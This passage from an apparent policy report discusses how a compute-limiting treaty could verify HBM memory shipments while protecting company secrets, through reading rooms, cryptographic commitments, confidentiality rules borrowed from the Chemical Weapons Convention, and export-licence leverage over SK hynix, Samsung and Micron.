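WSTS, however, collects market statistics and does not check its members' shipments against a packaging site's receipts. A collector for a treaty would need to see customers' names and delivery addresses. It could match the records itself and report only the gaps to the treaty body. In the March example, it would report the packaging site's 2,400 unexplained stacks but not the 3.8 million stacks in finished accelerators.

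The treaty body would then have to trust the collector or audit it regularly. Hackers could also steal the whole industry's secrets from one place. An accounting firm chosen and paid by the treaty body would be a better collector than an association run by the memory makers, because an association would raise antitrust questions and would in effect let the companies check themselves.

#### Reading rooms

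In a reading room, the company keeps its documents in its own building, where auditors read them and take away only the notes that the rules allow. Companies do something similar during mergers, when a few outside advisers study both sides' prices and report only their conclusions. A reading room would work well for prices, contracts and test logs, which auditors need to see only occasionally.

Inspecting records at the companies' premises would work badly for shipment lists. An auditor in Icheon could not check SK hynix's list against a Taiwanese site's receipts without bringing those receipts, and would have to repeat the comparison for every site and maker. The company could also alter its records between visits unless it had already filed something that committed it to their contents.

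#### The chemical convention's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex limits the secretariat to the minimum information it needs and requires it to grade documents by sensitivity. Staff can see a confidential document only if their job requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. As far as verification allows, the secretariat must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from. A special commission can settle disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaks.

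A compute treaty could adopt most of these rules, but two would cause trouble. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, which would worry a company with billions of dollars at stake. A compensation fund paid for by the member states would be more reassuring. The annex also gives each member routine access to the others' declarations. If a compute treaty did the same, Chinese officials would receive Micron's customer list and American officials CXMT's.

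The IAEA's nuclear inspections are a better model on this point, because the agency ordinarily doesn't share one state's detailed declarations with other states. The disadvantage is that Washington and Beijing would have to accept the treaty body's conclusions about each other without seeing the evidence. They might insist on having their own nationals among the staff who match the records, which would reassure the two governments but alarm the companies.

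#### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The company files a code calculated from a record, and the code reveals nothing about the record until the company opens it. For a shipment list, it would work like this:

1. At the end of the month, the maker attaches a long random number to each shipment record.
2. It runs the record and the random number through a hash function, a standard calculation that produces a short code, and files the code with the treaty body.
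3. When auditors choose that shipment for a check, the maker shows them the record and the random number.
4. The auditors repeat the calculation. If they get the same code, the record has not changed since the maker filed it.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing what a record says. A shipment might have only 20 plausible customers, 30 dates and 1,000 quantities, which makes 600,000 combinations. Without the random number, a rival could run them all through the hash function in seconds and see which one matched.

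A commitment proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true in the first place. The treaty body would also learn nothing from the unopened codes about totals or new buyers. A more advanced type, the Pedersen commitment, would allow it to check totals:

> commitment = g^quantity × h^random number

Here g and h are fixed public values, and the multiplication follows special rules that make it impractical to work backwards. Multiplying commitments together adds the quantities and the random numbers in the exponents, so the product is a commitment to the total quantity.

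Suppose SK hynix, Samsung and Micron deliver 2 million, 1.2 million and 0.8 million stacks to the same packaging site. Each files a commitment to its quantity and privately sends its random number to the site, which already knows how many stacks it received from each. The site then reports the total, 4 million, and the sum of the three random numbers. The treaty body multiplies the three commitments together and compares the result with a commitment it calculates from the site's two figures. If they match, the site's total agrees with the makers' filings, and the treaty body has not seen how much any one maker delivered. If the site had reported 3.9 million, the two would not have matched.

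The method would not catch a maker and a site that had agreed on the same false quantity. No one appears to have published a trial of it with memory shipments. A treaty body would also have to persuade governments to trust calculations that few officials could check for themselves.

Ordinary commitments have two more immediate uses. Makers could file commitments to their lists of stack serial numbers, which are easy to commit to but too sensitive to hand over. They could also commit now to their shipment records since 2022. This would cost them very little and reveal nothing, and if a treaty came into force in 2029, they could not quietly rewrite the earlier records to suit it.

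A treaty would probably need to combine several of these methods. Named shipment and stock records should go to the small matching unit, because using codes, totals or reading rooms instead would rule out checks that the count depends on. Auditors could read prices, contracts and test logs at the companies' offices. Member governments would see only delayed totals and the results of inspections. The companies would still have to trust a few dozen people with their customers' names.

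### The companies' interests

The shortage of memory makes this a relatively good time to ask the companies to cooperate. SK hynix, already sold out until 2029, says that demand for its HBM is twice what it can supply, according to The Business Times. If that demand is genuine, the company could lose half of it and still sell everything it makes. If Samsung and Micron had to file the same declarations, customers would also have no practical way to avoid them by switching suppliers.

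However, the makers have to think beyond the shortage. SK hynix's two largest customers provided more than a quarter of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so offending either would be serious. Memory is also cyclical. SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, when prices were low and buyers had plenty of choice. A designer that blamed the company for a leak in 2027 could retaliate in the next downturn.

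The makers might worry more about the treaty itself than about the reporting. If it halved production from 10 million accelerators a year to 5 million, and each used eight memory stacks, demand would fall by 40 million stacks a year. At an illustrative $400 a stack, that is $16 billion a year. While demand is far above supply, it could fall somewhat without reducing the number of stacks sold, though prices would probably fall at once. A company that opposed the treaty to protect its revenue might find it easier to object publicly on the grounds of customer privacy.

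The makers also have reason to fear that governments would use the data for other purposes. After the 2021 survey, the Commerce Department said it would investigate claims of unusually high prices for some chips, although it had presented the survey as a way to ease the shortage. *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that a trade group that includes all three makers opposed intervention in the memory supply, saying it would make the shortage worse. Knowing how many stacks each customer received would make it much easier for a government to tell the makers whom to supply, though the group's campaign was not about reporting.

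The treaty's implementing laws should therefore stop governments from using declarations to set prices, direct supplies or collect taxes. Officials who suspected a price-fixing cartel could still use their ordinary powers to demand the original invoices.

Reporting would benefit the companies too. Samsung and SK hynix both face questions about how their memory reached China, and a verified list of shipments would be much better evidence than a press statement. One international form might also replace several national ones, if the United States and South Korea agreed to accept it.

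Fixed fines alone would be a poor way to secure compliance. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won between July and September 2026, or about 38 billion won an hour. A fine of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) would cost it 16 minutes of profit. Penalties would need to be a percentage of revenue, or the loss of something the company could not easily buy, such as an export licence.

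### Licences for Korean plants in China

The United States already controls one such licence. Samsung and SK hynix own large plants in China that make flash memory and ordinary DRAM, and those plants need American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, SK hynix received permission to supply its plants for one year. A year later SK hynix became a "validated end-user", which let it bring in most equipment without separate licences.

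In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would revoke this status at the end of the year. The bureau now requires SK hynix to submit a yearly plan of the American equipment it expects to need. In December 2025 the company received a licence for 2026, which also covered Samsung, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reported that both companies would have to reapply each year from 2027. There appeared to be no public report of a 2027 licence by early December 2026.

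The United States could ask for HBM shipment records as a condition of the next licence. Samsung and SK Hynix would find it hard to refuse, because they are still spending heavily in China. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027. A yearly licence would also let officials regularly check whether the companies had kept their promises.

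A dispute in late 2026 shows how strong this leverage is, but also that the United States could lose a large investment by pressing too hard. In November, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was holding back approval for American equipment that SK hynix needed at its flash-memory plant in Dalian. According to *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (TechSpot, 2026), the delay put at risk the company's plan to spend about $45 billion in New York State, where its subsidiary Solidigm wants to build two plants. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues more broadly that Washington needs the Korean companies too.

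China can put pressure on the same companies. Its competition regulator approved SK hynix's purchase of Intel's Dalian plant with conditions on prices and production for five years from December 2021. After that, SK hynix may ask the regulator to lift them. In 2023 China also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, after saying Micron had failed a security review. If SK hynix gave its records to Washington alone, it might expect similar treatment.

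American subsidies would be much weaker leverage. SK hynix may receive up to $458 million for its packaging plant in Indiana, which is about 16 hours of profit at its recent rate. The subsidy programme does already require companies to submit some information about their management and technology.

Licences would be most useful for starting a trial. The United States could offer Samsung and SK hynix multi-year licences if they filed test declarations with an independent accounting firm. This would restore some of the certainty they lost in 2025, and no government would need to see the records. But the offer would give Micron no reason to cooperate, so its participation would require a different incentive or an American law. Licences would also be a poor basis for a permanent system, since any president could change the terms and China would have little reason to trust figures that depended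 on an American licence.

### Equal duties and a part in writing the rules

All three makers should have to file the same form from the same date, with the same penalties. If only the Korean companies reported, Micron could offer its customers more privacy. Micron is too small to take all the business, but some designers might move their most secret products there. Equal duties would also make difficult conversations with customers easier, because salespeople could truthfully say that every supplier had to disclose the same facts. CXMT should join on the same terms, or it would become the obvious choice for buyers that wanted to avoid the treaty body.

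The chemical industry shows how companies can help design a system that inspects them. Its representatives advised governments during the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention and met officials at a large conference in Canberra in 1989. Governments ran dozens of trial inspections, many at working chemical plants, before negotiators finished the text in 1992. The trials helped governments learn what inspectors needed to see and what a plant could reasonably hide. Under the final rules for challenge inspections, a site may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and remove confidential papers from view, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

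Memory makers could run a similar trial with old data. One maker and one packaging company could give an accounting firm their records for three months of 2023, and the firm could try to match every shipment. Records that old would do little harm if they leaked. The trial would show how many gaps arose from ordinary mistakes, how long the gaps took to explain, and which fields on the form were unnecessary. Customers would have to agree, but they might do so more readily for products they no longer sell.

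The companies might weaken the rules while helping to write them. They might press to report only national totals, or for an exemption for sales to well-known designers, similar to the one in the January 2025 rule on chip factories. Governments should consult the companies on how to protect each figure but decide for themselves which figures the treaty body needs.

The chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support their treaty. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales. A compute treaty could use the same incentive by barring accelerator designers and packaging companies in member countries from buying HBM from a maker that does not report. Since four American designers buy most of the world's HBM, a maker that refused to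 report would lose most of its market, a much larger loss than a leak is likely to cause.
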